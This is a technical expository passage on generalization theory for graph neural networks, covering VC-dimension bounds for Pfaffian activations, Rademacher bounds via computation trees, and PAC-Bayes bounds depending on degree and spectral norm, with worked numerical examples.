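Marek Karpinski and Angus Macintyre introduced the method for ordinary neural networks in *Polynomial bounds for VC dimension of sigmoidal and general Pfaffian neural networks* (1997). When $m$ graphs are held fixed and the weights vary, a graph's predicted label changes only when the network's output for that graph crosses the decision threshold. The weight settings at which some output equals the threshold form surfaces that divide the weight space into regions, and all settings within a region produce the same labeling of the $m$ graphs.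 Shattering the graphs requires all $2^m$ possible labelings, and therefore at least $2^m$ regions.

Suppose a network has a single weight and its output on each graph is a polynomial of degree 10 in that weight. Each output crosses the threshold at most 10 times, so the crossings for six graphs divide the possible weights into at most 61 intervals. Six graphs have 64 labellings, so the network cannot shatter them, and its VC dimension is at most 5. The same argument gives no bound for the classifiers $\sin(\omega t)$, because the sine crosses zero infinitely often as $\omega$ grows, and their VC dimension is infinite.

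Sigmoid networks are not polynomials, but their activation functions are Pfaffian, and Pfaffian functions share many of the useful properties of polynomials. A *Pfaffian chain* is a list of smooth functions $f_1,\dots,f_r$ in which every partial derivative of $f_j$ is a polynomial in the variables and in $f_1,\dots,f_j$. A *Pfaffian function* is a polynomial in the variables and the functions of such a chain. Its format $(\alpha,\beta,r)$ consists of the highest degree $\alpha$ among the derivative polynomials, the degree $\beta$ of the polynomial that defines the function, and the length $r$ of the chain.

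The logistic sigmoid $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ satisfies $\sigma'=\sigma(1-\sigma)$, so it forms a chain by itself and has format (2, 1, 1). The hyperbolic tangent has the same format, since its derivative is $1-\tanh^2$. The arctangent needs a chain of two functions because its derivative $g=1/(1+x^2)$ is not a polynomial. Since $g'=-2xg^2$ is a polynomial in $x$ and $g$, $g$ can come first and the arctangent second. Sine and cosine cannot form a chain because each is the other's derivative up to sign, so neither can come first. The solution set of a system of Pfaffian equations has finitely many connected components, and the formats give an explicit upper bound on their number.

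D'Inverno, Bianchini and Scarselli (2024), in *VC dimension of Graph Neural Networks with Pfaffian activation functions*, wrote out the argument for modern MPNNs. Their simplest network has the layer that Morris and colleagues used to match colour refinement, with a bias vector added. Every number that the network computes gets its own variable, and each layer becomes a set of equations:

$$x_v^{(\ell)}-\sigma\Big(W_1^{(\ell)}x_v^{(\ell-1)}+W_2^{(\ell)}\!\!\sum_{u\in\mathcal{N}(v)}\!x_u^{(\ell-1)}+b^{(\ell)}\Big)=0.$$

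With equations for the $q$ input features of each node and one for the output, a graph with $n$ nodes and a network with $L$ layers of width $h$ give $s=nhL+nq+1$ equations. If $B$ limits the number of connected pieces that any selection of up to $P$ such equations can have in weight space, where $P$ is the number of parameters, Karpinski and Macintyre's theorem gives

$$\mathrm{VCdim}\le 2\log_2 B+P\,(16+2\log_2 s).$$

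The known limit on $B$ contains the factor $2^{r(r-1)/2}$, where $r$ is the total length of the chain, and this factor outweighs the others. A logistic network applies its activation $nhL+1$ times per graph, and each application adds one function to the chain. The $P$ selected equations may all come from different graphs, so $r=P(nhL+1)$. Taking the logarithm leaves $r^2$, and the VC dimension is at most of the order

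$$P^2\,n^2\,h^2\,L^2.$$

The bound for the original model does not depend on $L$, because the model's final vectors satisfy a single fixed-point equation per node, however many steps it takes to reach them.

### Activation functions and recurrent networks

The bound depends heavily on the activation function. The table lists the known upper bounds, collected by D'Inverno and colleagues, up to constant factors. For recurrent networks, $n$ is the sequence length.

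| Activation | Feedforward network | Recurrent network | Original GNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | $P\log P$ | $Pn$ | $P\log n$ |
| Piecewise polynomial, such as ReLU | $P^2$ | $P^2n$ | $P^2n\log n$ |
| Logistic sigmoid or tanh | $P^4$ | $P^4n^2$ | $P^4n^2$ |

Sigmoid recurrent networks and sigmoid GNNs have the same bound. A recurrent network applies the same weights at every position of a sequence, and a GNN applies the same weights at every node, so the number of computing units grows with the number of positions or nodes, $n$, while the number of parameters stays fixed. A feedforward network doesn't reuse weights in this way, and its bound lacks the factor $n^2$.

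The high powers in the last row may be due more to the proof than to the networks. D'Inverno and colleagues attribute them to the current limits of the theory of Pfaffian functions, for which tight bounds are harder to obtain than for polynomials. For recurrent networks, Koiran and Sontag (1998), in *Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension of recurrent neural networks*, proved lower and upper bounds that are far apart. For a tanh network with $w$ weights and sequences of length $k$, the VC dimension lies between roughly $wk$ and $w^4k^2$. With 1,000 weights and sequences of length 20, these bounds are 20,000 and $4\times10^{14}$.

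Scarselli and colleagues also suggest that GNNs generalize better as the number of connected nodes increases. The sigmoid bound does not support this, since it grows with $n$, and an upper bound alone cannot show whether the true generalization gap grows or shrinks.

### Exponents and experiments for modern MPNNs

In a modern MPNN, the number of parameters $P$ depends on the depth $L$ and the width $h$, so depth and width affect the bound both directly and through $P$. The simple network above has about $2h^2$ parameters per layer, so $P$ is about $2h^2L$ and the factor $P^2h^2L^2$ in the bound grows as $h^6L^4$. The bound also grows as $n^2$ in the number of nodes and $q^2$ in the number of input features. In terms of parameters alone, it is at most of order $P^4$, because $hL$ cannot grow faster than $P$.

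D'Inverno and colleagues compared the bounds with trained networks on three datasets: 1,113 proteins labeled as enzymes or non-enzymes, 4,110 molecules from an anticancer screen (NCI1), and 344 compounds tested for whether they cause cancer in rats (PTC-MR). They trained networks with tanh or arctangent activations for 500 epochs, ten times per setting. They varied the width from 8 to 128 in three-layer networks, and the depth from two to six layers in networks of width 32. They report that training accuracy minus test accuracy changed consistently with the bounds as width and depth increased.

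This evidence concerns only the direction of the effect. When the width rises from 8 to 128, $h^6$ grows by a factor of almost 17 million, and its square root, which enters the bound on the gap, grows by about 4,000. The measured gap cannot grow by that much, because a difference between two accuracies never exceeds 1. D'Inverno and colleagues acknowledge that they have no lower bounds and no precise formula linking the VC dimension to the measured difference. They also prove a version of their bound that replaces the number of nodes with the number of colours from colour refinement, an idea that Morris and colleagues had developed for ReLU networks.

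Even for a small network, the VC bound requires far more data than a dataset such as QM9 contains. Jegelka gives the sigmoid bound for the original model as $P^2h^2n^2$, up to a constant. If the constant is one, a network with $P=1{,}000$ parameters and width $h=32$, applied to graphs with $n=20$ nodes, has a bound of $10^6\times1{,}024\times400\approx4\times10^{11}$. With this value, the VC bound on the generalization gap falls below 1 only after about two trillion labelled graphs, while QM9 has 134,000.

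A much cruder argument gives a smaller bound here. If a computer stores each weight in 32 bits, 1,000 weights have $2^{32{,}000}$ possible settings. The network then computes at most that many functions and cannot shatter more than 32,000 graphs, so most of the $4\times10^{11}$ comes from the method of proof. With 134,000 training graphs, the bound for finite classes limits the gap to 0.29 at 95 percent confidence. For a network with a million weights, the same argument would need over 11 million graphs to guarantee anything.

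### From graphs to computation trees

Two years after the first VC bound, Garg and colleagues bounded the Rademacher complexity of an MPNN. Their bound was the first for MPNNs to depend on the data, through the size of the node features, the maximum degree and the margins. The same paper also identified graph properties that message passing cannot compute.

Their network uses the same two weight matrices at every node and in every layer:

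$$x_v^{(\ell)}=\phi\Big(W_1x_v^{(0)}+W_2\,\rho\Big(\sum_{u\in\mathcal{N}(v)}g\big(x_u^{(\ell-1)}\big)\Big)\Big).$$

Each layer combines the messages from the neighbours with the node's *original* features, which have the same dimension $h$ as the hidden vectors. The functions $\phi$, $\rho$ and $g$ map zero to zero and have Lipschitz constants $C_\phi$, $C_\rho$ and $C_g$. Each entry of $\phi$'s output has absolute value at most $b$, which is 1 for tanh. The feature vectors have norm at most $B_x$, and the matrices have spectral norms at most $B_1$ and $B_2$. After the last layer, a logistic classifier with weight vector $\beta$ of norm at most $B_\beta$ turns each node's vector into a probability. The network averages these probabilities over the nodes and predicts label 1 if the average exceeds one half.

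The margin here is the probability of the correct label minus that of the wrong one. The loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and falls linearly to 0 as the margin rises from 0 to $\gamma$. If $\mathcal{J}_\gamma$ is the class of these losses, the Rademacher bound limits the error rate to the sum of the average training loss, $2\,\hat{\mathfrak{R}}(\mathcal{J}_\gamma)$, and the same confidence term as before.

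The first step in bounding $\hat{\mathfrak{R}}(\mathcal{J}_\gamma)$ is to replace graphs with trees. The *computation tree* of a node records everything that reaches it by message passing. The root is the node itself, its children are its neighbours, their children are *their* neighbours, and so on for $L$ levels. In formaldehyde, the oxygen atom has one child, the carbon. The carbon has three children, the two hydrogens and the oxygen again, since messages pass both ways along a bond. A node's final vector depends only on its computation tree. In a six-node cycle and in two triangles, every node has two children at every level, so all twelve trees are the same, which is another way to see why no MPNN separates the two graphs.

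Because the readout averages over the nodes, the network's output for a graph equals its expected output on the tree of a randomly chosen node. Write $f(T)$ for the output on a tree $T$, and $T_i$ for the tree of a random node in the $i$-th graph. The Rademacher complexity then satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_\sigma\sup_f\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\sigma_i\,\mathbb{E}_{T_i}[f(T_i)]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{T_1,\dots,T_N}\,\mathbb{E}_\sigma\sup_f\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\sigma_i f(T_i),$$

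since choosing the best function separately for each draw of trees can only increase the fit. The right side is the complexity of a class that sees one tree per graph. The number of nodes has dropped out, so a molecule with 20 atoms and a network with 20 million users count the same if their maximum degrees agree. This step relies on the average. A readout that sums over the nodes, as in GIN, would bring a factor of $n$ back.

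### How a change of weights spreads up the tree

The second step determines how much the output can change when the weights change slightly. If small changes have small effects, a finite grid of weight settings represents the whole class, and the logarithm of the number of grid points can replace $\ln|\mathcal{F}|$.

Suppose the matrices change from $W_1,W_2$ to $W_1',W_2'$, and let $\Delta_\ell$ be the largest resulting change in the vector at the root of a tree with $\ell$ levels. Part of the change arises at the root itself, where the new matrices act on the root's features and on the sum of the messages. The rest comes from the children. Each child's vector has changed by at most $\Delta_{\ell-1}$, there are at most $D$ children, and the change passes through $g$, $\rho$, $W_2$ and $\phi$ on its way up. With $\mathcal{C}=C_\rho C_gC_\phi B_2$, which Garg and colleagues call the percolation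 complexity, this gives

$$\Delta_\ell\le \mathcal{C}D\,\Delta_{\ell-1}+C_\phi\big(B_x\|W_1-W_1'\|+\bar R\,\|W_2-W_2'\|\big),$$

where $\bar R$ is the largest possible length of the aggregated message. Applying the inequality at every level produces a geometric series:

$$\Delta_L\le M\big(B_x\|W_1-W_1'\|+\bar R\,\|W_2-W_2'\|\big),\qquad M=C_\phi\big(1+\mathcal{C}D+\dots+(\mathcal{C}D)^{L-1}\big).$$

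The aggregated message has two limits. Each child's vector has $h$ entries of size at most $b$, so its length is at most $b\sqrt h$. Following the features up the tree gives another limit, which grows with depth in the same way as $M$. Both hold, so the smaller one counts:

$$\bar R\le C_\rho C_g D\,\min\{\,b\sqrt h,\ B_1B_xM\,\}.$$

The third step counts grid points. The two matrices have $h^2$ entries each and $\beta$ has $h$. A grid fine enough to keep the change in predicted probability below $\varepsilon$ therefore needs a number of points whose logarithm is about $3h^2\ln(\text{const}/\varepsilon)$. This is a covering number argument: a covering number is the fewest balls of a given radius that cover a space. Dudley's entropy integral, a standard tool that combines grids of different fineness, then yields the final bound:

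$$\hat{\mathfrak{R}}(\mathcal{J}_\gamma)\le\frac{4}{\gamma N}+\frac{24\,h\,B_\beta Z}{\gamma\sqrt N}\sqrt{3\ln Q},\qquad Z=C_\phi\big(B_1B_x+B_2\bar R\big),$$

$$Q=24B_\beta\sqrt N\,\max\big\{Z,\ M\sqrt h\,\max\{B_xB_1,\ \bar R B_2\}\big\}.$$

Here $Z$ is the largest possible norm of the root's vector. Garg and colleagues let the spectral norms of the trained matrices replace $B_1$ and $B_2$, so neither has to be fixed in advance.

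### Mild and exponential growth with depth

Changes fade on their way up the tree if the product $\mathcal{C}D$ is below 1, and can grow at every level if it is above 1. The bounds below omit logarithmic factors and are shown next to those for recurrent networks whose largest stretching factor is below, equal to or above 1.

| Spread per level | MPNN | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{C}D<1$ | $hD/(\gamma\sqrt N)$ | $h/(\gamma\sqrt N)$ |
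| $\mathcal{C}D=1$ | $hDL/(\gamma\sqrt N)$ | $hL/(\gamma\sqrt N)$ |
| $\mathcal{C}D>1$ | $hD\sqrt{hL}/(\gamma\sqrt N)$ | $h\sqrt{hL}/(\gamma\sqrt N)$ |

The columns differ only by the factor $D$. As Jegelka observes, a sequence is a tree in which every node has one child.

Depth contributes only $\sqrt L$, even though changes grow at every level, because the activation is bounded. The exponentially large $M$ appears inside the logarithm of $Q$, where it contributes a term proportional to $L$, and the square root reduces this to $\sqrt L$. Outside the logarithm, the limit $b\sqrt h$ keeps $Z$ from growing with depth. ReLU has no such limit, so the minimum in $\bar R$ reduces to its second entry and $Z$ grows like $(\mathcal{C}D)^{L-1}$. With $\mathcal{C}D=4$, going from 3 layers to 12 about doubles the bound for tanh but multiplies the bound for ReLU by more than 260,000. Vasileiou and colleagues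 use the exponential form, with the degree raised to the power $L-1$, when they compare this result with later PAC-Bayes bounds.

The condition $\mathcal{C}D<1$ is hard to meet. If $\phi$, $\rho$ and $g$ all have Lipschitz constant 1, $W_2$ must shrink every vector to less than a quarter of its length for a molecule with $D=4$, and to less than a thousandth for a social network in which someone has 1,000 contacts. Averaging over neighbours relaxes the condition. If every node has $D$ neighbours, averaging puts a factor of $1/D$ into $\mathcal{C}$, which cancels the $D$ in the condition.

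Garg and colleagues compared their bound with the VC bound of Scarselli and colleagues. They state that the VC bound grows with the fourth power of the number of hidden units and the square of both the feature length and the number of nodes. In Garg's network, the number of hidden units and the feature length both equal $h$, so the VC dimension is of order $h^6n^2$. This gives a generalization gap of order $h^3n/\sqrt N$, while the new bound gives $hD\sqrt{hL}/(\gamma\sqrt N)$. For width $h=32$, $n=20$ nodes, maximum degree $D=4$, $L=3$ layers and $\gamma=1$, the numerators are about 655,000 and 1,250, so the new bound is about 500 times smaller, ignoring constants.

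The bound is still vacuous once its constants are included. For the same network with all norms, Lipschitz constants and $b$ equal to 1, $M=21$, $\bar R\approx22.6$ and $Z\approx23.6$. With 134,000 training graphs, $2\,\hat{\mathfrak{R}}(\mathcal{J}_\gamma)$ is about 700, while an error rate cannot exceed 1. The term falls below 1 only with more than 90 billion graphs. Smaller margins increase it further, and $\gamma=0.1$ multiplies it by ten.

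The proof can nevertheless be extended to other networks. Garg and colleagues sketched an extension to networks that number each node's neighbours, but they expect a worse bound because the complexity of the aggregation grows rapidly with the number of neighbours. Vasileiou and colleagues report that Karczewski and others extended the analysis in 2024 to equivariant MPNNs, whose outputs transform along with their inputs, for example when a molecule is rotated.

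### Training and graph structure

Neither the VC bound nor the Rademacher bound depends on how training chooses the weights. Both hold for every function in the class, including the one with the largest generalization gap. Vasileiou and colleagues call such bounds inherently pessimistic, because practical optimizers tend not to pick the worst function. The Rademacher bound does depend on the norms of the final weights and the margins on the training graphs, but two training methods that reach the same norms and margins get the same guarantee, even if one generalizes much better.

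The VC bound depends on the structure of the graphs only through their size, and the Rademacher bound only through their maximum degree. A single hub can therefore dominate the Rademacher bound. If one user in a sample of social networks has 10,000 contacts and all others have at most 100, the factor $D$ is at least 100 times as large as without that user.

Regular graphs show how much information the maximum degree leaves out. If the graphs have no node features and every node has three neighbours, all nodes in all graphs have the same computation tree, so Garg's network gives every graph the same label. For 1,000 such graphs, the true Rademacher complexity of the losses is below 0.02, but the bound is about 2,800 with width 32, three layers, $\gamma=1$ and all other constants equal to 1.

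## PAC-Bayes bounds: from maximum degree to graph structure, 2020–2026

Unlike the VC and Rademacher bounds, PAC-Bayes bounds fix a probability distribution over the weights before training, and they grow with the distance between this distribution and the trained weights. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct": with high probability, the guarantee holds up to a small error. Liao, Urtasun and Zemel (2020) derived such bounds for GCNs and MPNNs in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Generalization Bounds for Graph Neural Networks*. Their bounds depend on the graph only through its maximum degree. Later papers replaced the degree with quantities that capture more of the graph's structure.

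### The theorem

Let $\mathcal{P}$ be the distribution fixed in advance, called the prior, and $\mathcal{Q}$ a second distribution over the weights, called the posterior. In Bayesian statistics, the posterior follows from the prior by Bayes' rule. Here $\mathcal{Q}$ can be any distribution, and it may depend on the training data. Write $R(\mathcal{Q})$ and $\hat R(\mathcal{Q})$ for the expected error and the training error of a network with weights drawn from $\mathcal{Q}$, averaged over the draws. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far $\mathcal{Q}$ lies from $\mathcal{P}$:

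$$\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{Q}\,\|\,\mathcal{P})=\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\mathcal{Q}}\Big[\ln\frac{\mathcal{Q}(w)}{\mathcal{P}(w)}\Big].$$

It is zero if the two distributions agree and large if $\mathcal{Q}$ favours weights that $\mathcal{P}$ makes unlikely. Liao and colleagues use a version of the theorem by David McAllester. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training sample, every posterior $\mathcal{Q}$ satisfies

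$$R(\mathcal{Q})\le\hat R(\mathcal{Q})+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{Q}\,\|\,\mathcal{P})+\ln(2N/\delta)}{2(N-1)}}.$$

For a finite class, the PAC-Bayes bound is close to the earlier one. Suppose the prior gives each of 1,024 classifiers the same probability, and the posterior puts all its probability on the one that training selects. The divergence is then $\ln 1024$, which equals the $\ln|\mathcal{F}|$ term in the earlier bound. With 1,000 molecules and 95 percent confidence, the square-root term is 0.09, compared with 0.07 in the earlier bound. An uneven prior can give a smaller value, because the divergence is only $\ln 2$ if training selects a classifier with prior probability one half.

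The proof has three steps. Write $\Delta(w)$ for the generalization gap at weights $w$. First, Jensen's inequality gives, for any function $g$ of the weights,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{Q}}[g]\le\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{Q}\,\|\,\mathcal{P})+\ln\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{P}}[e^{g}],$$

which replaces an average over the posterior with one over the prior. Set $g=2(N-1)\Delta(w)^2$. Second, weights drawn from the prior do not depend on the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to them, and it implies that $e^{g}$ averages at most $2N$ over samples. Third, by Markov's inequality, the prior average of $e^g$ exceeds $2N/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. Solving for the average gap gives the theorem. The divergence accounts for the fact that training uses the sample to choose the function.

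### From random weights to one trained network

A trained network has a single setting of its weights, and if the prior is continuous, the divergence of a single point from it is infinite. The proof therefore adds Gaussian noise $u$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the trained weights $w$. As Vasileiou and colleagues point out, the noise is only a device of the proof, and the network itself stays deterministic. If the prior is a Gaussian around zero with the same standard deviation, the divergence is

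$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac{|w|^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

More noise thus lowers the divergence, but it must not change the predictions. Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues turned this trade-off into a lemma in 2017. Suppose that, with probability at least one half, the noise changes every output of the network by less than $\gamma/4$ on all possible inputs. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(f_w)\le\hat R_\gamma(f_w)+\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathrm{KL}+\ln(8N/\delta)}{2(N-1)}},$$

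where $\hat R_\gamma$ is the training error at margin threshold $\gamma$.

The quarter arises because a margin is the difference between two outputs. If each output moves by less than $\gamma/4$, the margin moves by less than $\gamma/2$. So every graph that $f_w$ misclassifies has a margin below $\gamma/2$ under the noisy network, and every training graph with a margin below $\gamma/2$ under the noisy network has a margin below $\gamma$ under $f_w$. The PAC-Bayes theorem connects the two statements. The proof discards the noise draws that move the outputs too far, which are at most half of all draws. This at most doubles the divergence and adds $2\ln 2$, which accounts for the 2 and the 8 in the formula.

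For example, a network with 1,000 weights of size 0.1 has $|w|^2=10$. If it is trained on 134,000 graphs, as many as QM9 contains, and its outputs tolerate noise with $\sigma=0.1$, the divergence is 500 and the root is 0.06. If they tolerate only $\sigma=0.01$, the divergence is 50,000 and the root is 0.61. Completing the bound requires finding how much noise a GNN tolerates.

### Noise in a GCN

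Liao and colleagues count the averaging readout as a layer, so a network with $L$ layers spreads features along edges $L-1$ times. They follow the longest node vector from layer to layer. In the diffusion matrix $S$, the entries in the row of a node $v$ add up to at most $\sqrt{\deg(v)+1}$. One layer can therefore lengthen the longest vector by a factor of at most $\sqrt{D+1}\,\|W_\ell\|$, where $\|\cdot\|$ is the spectral norm. The same factor limits the growth of a change that began in an earlier layer, and each layer adds a new change from its own noise $U_\ell$. If no $\|U_\ell\|$ exceeds $\|W_\ell\|/L$ and all feature vectors have length at most $B_x$, the output changes by at most

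$$e\,B_x\,(D+1)^{\frac{L-1}{2}}\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{L}\|W_i\|\Big)\sum_{k=1}^{L}\frac{\|U_k\|}{\|W_k\|}.$$

The factor $e$ comes from $(1+1/L)^L$, the most that the noise can add to the product of the norms.

With probability at least one half, Gaussian noise gives no layer a spectral norm above $\sigma\sqrt{2h\ln(4Lh)}$. Setting the output change equal to $\gamma/4$ then determines the largest permissible $\sigma$. This value depends on the trained weights, while the prior, which has the same $\sigma$, must not. Liao and colleagues therefore prove the bound for a grid of possible values and combine the results, which adds only a logarithmic term. The result is

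$$R(f)\le\hat R_\gamma(f)+O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{B_x^2\,(D+1)^{L-1}L^2h\ln(Lh)\,\Phi(w)+\ln(NL/\delta)}{\gamma^2N}}\right),$$

$$\Phi(w)=\prod_{i=1}^{L}\|W_i\|^2\,\sum_{i=1}^{L}\frac{\|W_i\|_F^2}{\|W_i\|^2}.$$

The Frobenius norm $\|W\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. On graphs without edges, $D=0$ and the bound becomes the one Neyshabur and colleagues proved for ordinary ReLU networks.

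Accounts of this result give different exponents for the degree. In the GCN bound, $(D+1)^{L-1}$ is under the square root, so the bound on the generalization gap grows as $(D+1)^{(L-1)/2}$. For MPNNs, the exponent outside the root is $L-1$, or more exactly $(L+1)(L-2)/L$, which is slightly smaller.

### Noise in an MPNN

The MPNN in the paper is the network that Garg and colleagues had analysed, with the same matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ in every layer and a readout matrix $W_L$. Changes spread as they did in the Rademacher proof, so the geometric series returns. Let $\xi=C_\phi\big(1+\mathcal{C}(D+1)+\dots+(\mathcal{C}(D+1))^{L-2}\big)$, where $\mathcal{C}$ is the percolation complexity. Let $\lambda=\|W_1\|\,\|W_L\|$, and let $\zeta$ be the smallest of the three spectral norms. Except when $\mathcal{C}(D+1)$ is exactly 1, the gap is at most of order

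$$\sqrt{\frac{B_x^2\,\beta^{2(L+1)}L^2h\ln(Lh)\,|w|^2+\ln(N(L+1)/\delta)}{\gamma^2N}},\qquad \beta=\max\big\{\zeta^{-1},(\lambda\xi)^{1/L}\big\}.$$

Liao and colleagues compared how the three kinds of bound grow:

| Bound on the gap | Maximum degree | Hidden width |
|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | none, but grows with $n$ | $h^4$ |
| Rademacher complexity | $D^{L-1}\sqrt{\ln D^{2L-3}}$ | $h\sqrt{\ln h}$ |
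| PAC-Bayes | $D^{L-1}$ | $\sqrt{h\ln h}$ |

Two of these entries depend on how one reads the older results. The VC entry is $h^4$ rather than the $h^3$ that follows from Garg's comparison, because Liao and colleagues start from the coarser form $P^4n^2$ of the VC dimension. The Rademacher entry assumes an unbounded activation, such as ReLU. With tanh, Garg's bound grows only as $\sqrt L$ with depth, so for deep networks it is smaller than the PAC-Bayes bound. Liao and colleagues note that they could use a bounded activation in a similar way, but they left this out as impractical.

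### Values on real datasets

Liao and colleagues computed the Rademacher and PAC-Bayes bounds, including constants, for trained MPNNs of width 128. Their paper lists the natural logarithms of the bounds, which the table converts. PROTEINS is the protein dataset that D'Inverno and colleagues also used. The two IMDB datasets contain networks linking actors who appeared in the same films, labelled by genre. COLLAB contains 5,000 networks of scientific collaborators, labelled by field.

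| Dataset | Maximum degree | Rademacher, 2 layers | PAC-Bayes, 2 layers | Rademacher, 4 layers | PAC-Bayes, 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | 25 | 130,000 | 4,700 | 2.8 × 10¹⁰ | 4.0 × 10⁹ |
| IMDB-MULTI | 88 | 1.7 × 10⁷ | 4.2 × 10⁶ | 1.0 × 10¹³ | 2.1 × 10¹² |
| IMDB-BINARY | 135 | 3.5 × 10⁷ | 5.1 × 10⁶ | 4.2 × 10¹³ | 6.7 × 10¹² |
| COLLAB | 491 | 1.7 × 10⁹ | 2.6 × 10⁸ | 6.6 × 10¹⁷ | 3.2 × 10¹⁷ |

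Liao and colleagues acknowledge that all of these bounds are vacuous. The PAC-Bayes bound is smaller on every dataset, by a factor of 2 to 28. They write that the improvement generally grows with the maximum degree. This is true of the absolute difference between the bounds, but the ratio is largest on PROTEINS, which has the lowest degree. On synthetic random graphs, the PAC-Bayes bound is smaller in all cases but one, where the combination of eight layers and a low degree makes the factor $L^2$ matter more.

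The paper compares only the scaling of the VC bound. On PROTEINS, with up to 620 nodes per graph and 1,002 training graphs, $h^4n/\sqrt N$ is about 5 billion. This is roughly the size of the four-layer PAC-Bayes bound, but the comparison is loose because the figure omits the VC bound's constant and the VC bound applies to sigmoid and tanh networks.

### From the maximum degree to the spectral norm

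Liao and colleagues asked whether the maximum degree is the only property of a graph that affects generalization. Ju, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, replaced it with the spectral norm of the diffusion matrix. Their bound covers MPNNs with different weights in each layer, and GCNs as a special case. Let $s_i$ be a limit on the spectral norm of the weight matrices in layer $i$, $s_ir_i$ a limit on their Frobenius norm, $h_i$ the width of the layer and $B$ the largest possible loss. For any small $\epsilon>0$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

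$$R(f)\le(1+\epsilon)\hat R(f)+\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sqrt{\frac{C\,B\,h_i\,\max\big(\|X\|^2\|S\|^{2(L-1)}\big)\,r_i^2\prod_{j}s_j^2}{N}}+O\!\left(\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N^{3/4}}\right).$$

The maximum runs over all graphs in the distribution, and $C$ depends on the activations, the loss and the depth. Here $R$ and $\hat R$ are average losses, without a margin.

For the plain adjacency matrix, the spectral norm lies between $\sqrt D$ and $D$. A star attains the lower value. Regular graphs attain the upper one, so the new bound gains nothing on them. The symmetrically normalized matrix of a GCN never has a spectral norm above 1. With maximum degree 10 and four layers, and ignoring the "+1", the graph contributes these factors to the gap:

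| Bound | GCN, normalized matrix | MPNN, adjacency matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | $10^{3/2}\approx32$ | $10^3$ |
| Ju and colleagues | 1 | between 32 and $10^3$ |

The improved bound can reintroduce a dependence on the number of nodes. Liao's bound uses $B_x$, the length of the longest single feature vector, whereas the improved bound uses $\|X\|$, the spectral norm of the whole feature matrix. If all $n$ nodes have the same features, $\|X\|=\sqrt n\,B_x$.

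The proof measures noise tolerance by the curvature of the loss. The Hessian $\mathbf{H}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. If Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ shifts the weights, the first-order changes in the loss cancel on average, and the second-order change averages $\tfrac12\sigma^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(\mathbf{H})$, where the trace Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. A layer's share of the PAC-Bayes bound thus has one part that grows as $\sigma^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(\mathbf{H})$ and one, from the divergence, that shrinks as $s_i^2r_i^2/(\sigma^2N)$. At the best $\sigma$, their sum is proportional to

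$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\mathbf{H}^{(i)})\,s_i^2r_i^2}{N}}.$$

The chain rule then bounds the trace by a multiple of $\|X\|^2\|S\|^{2(L-1)}\prod_{j\ne i}s_j^2$. This step requires activations with smooth first and second derivatives, such as tanh, so it excludes ReLU.

### A matching lower bound

Ju and colleagues also constructed a case in which the gap is at least of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\|S\|^{2(L-1)}\prod_i s_i^2}{N}}$$

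with probability at least 0.1. Every graph is the complete graph with self-links, all nodes have the same features, and the diffusion matrix is the plain adjacency matrix, whose entries are all 1. Its spectral norm is $n$. The network has no nonlinearity, so each diffusion layer multiplies the output by $n$. The labels are coin tosses. The logistic loss takes one value for one label and a very different value for the other, with a difference proportional to $n^{L-1}\prod_is_i$. Among $N$ tosses, the share of each label strays from one half by about $1/\sqrt N$, and multiplying the two gives the gap.

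The lower and upper bounds grow in the same way with $\|S\|$ and the weight norms, but on this example $\|X\|$ alone makes the upper bound larger by a factor of $\sqrt n$. The example is also no evidence that the spectral norm is a better measure than the degree, because both equal $n$ in a complete graph with self-links. The large gap is in the loss, but because all graphs in the example are identical, the gap in the error *rate* is of order $1/\sqrt N$ for every network, whatever the spectral norm.

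### GCN bounds without a degree factor

Sun and Lin removed the degree from the margin bound for GCNs in 2024, as Yi (2026) reports in *Topology-Aware PAC-Bayesian Generalization Analysis for Graph Neural Networks*. The factor is unnecessary if one tracks the Frobenius norm of the matrix of node vectors instead of the length of the longest vector. Each layer multiplies this norm by at most $\|S\|\,\|W_\ell\|$. The norm is at most $\sqrt n\,B_x$ at the input, and the averaging readout cancels the $\sqrt n$. The factor $(D+1)^{L-1}$ thus becomes $\|S\|^{2(L-1)}$, which is 1 for a GCN. For example, in a star with 100 leaves, $\|S\|$ is 1 even though the hub's row in $S$ adds up to about 7.

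Sun and Lin's theorem also covers attacks that move each node's features by a distance of up to $\varepsilon$ and change the edges arbitrarily. The bound then contains $B_x+\varepsilon$ in place of $B_x$. Changing the edges does not increase the bound, since the normalized matrix has spectral norm at most 1 for every graph.

The bound is still far from informative. A favourable case is a two-layer GCN of width 128 with features of length 1, a margin of 1, and weight matrices of rank 1 and spectral norm 1. Even in this case, with the constants from Liao's proof, the bound falls below 1 only with more than six million training graphs.

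### Uneven noise

The noise so far has the same size in every direction of weight space. A network may be very sensitive to some weights and hardly sensitive to others, so Yi lets the noise vary. A sensitivity matrix $A_\ell$ for each layer limits the effect of the noise $u_\ell$ through

$$|f_{w+u}(G)-f_w(G)|^2\le\sum_\ell|A_\ell u_\ell|^2.$$

Minimizing the divergence under this constraint gives the noise in layer $\ell$ the covariance $\sigma^2R_\ell$ with

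$$R_\ell=\Big(I+\frac{16\kappa|w|^2}{\gamma^2}A_\ell^\top A_\ell\Big)^{-1},\qquad \kappa\approx4.05,$$

so there is less noise in the directions that affect the output most. For a network that sorts graphs into $K$ classes, the output consists of $K$ numbers. On any one graph, at most $K$ directions in a layer's weight space can change it to first order. Yi's first theorem therefore has $K$ where the earlier bounds have $h\ln(Lh)$:

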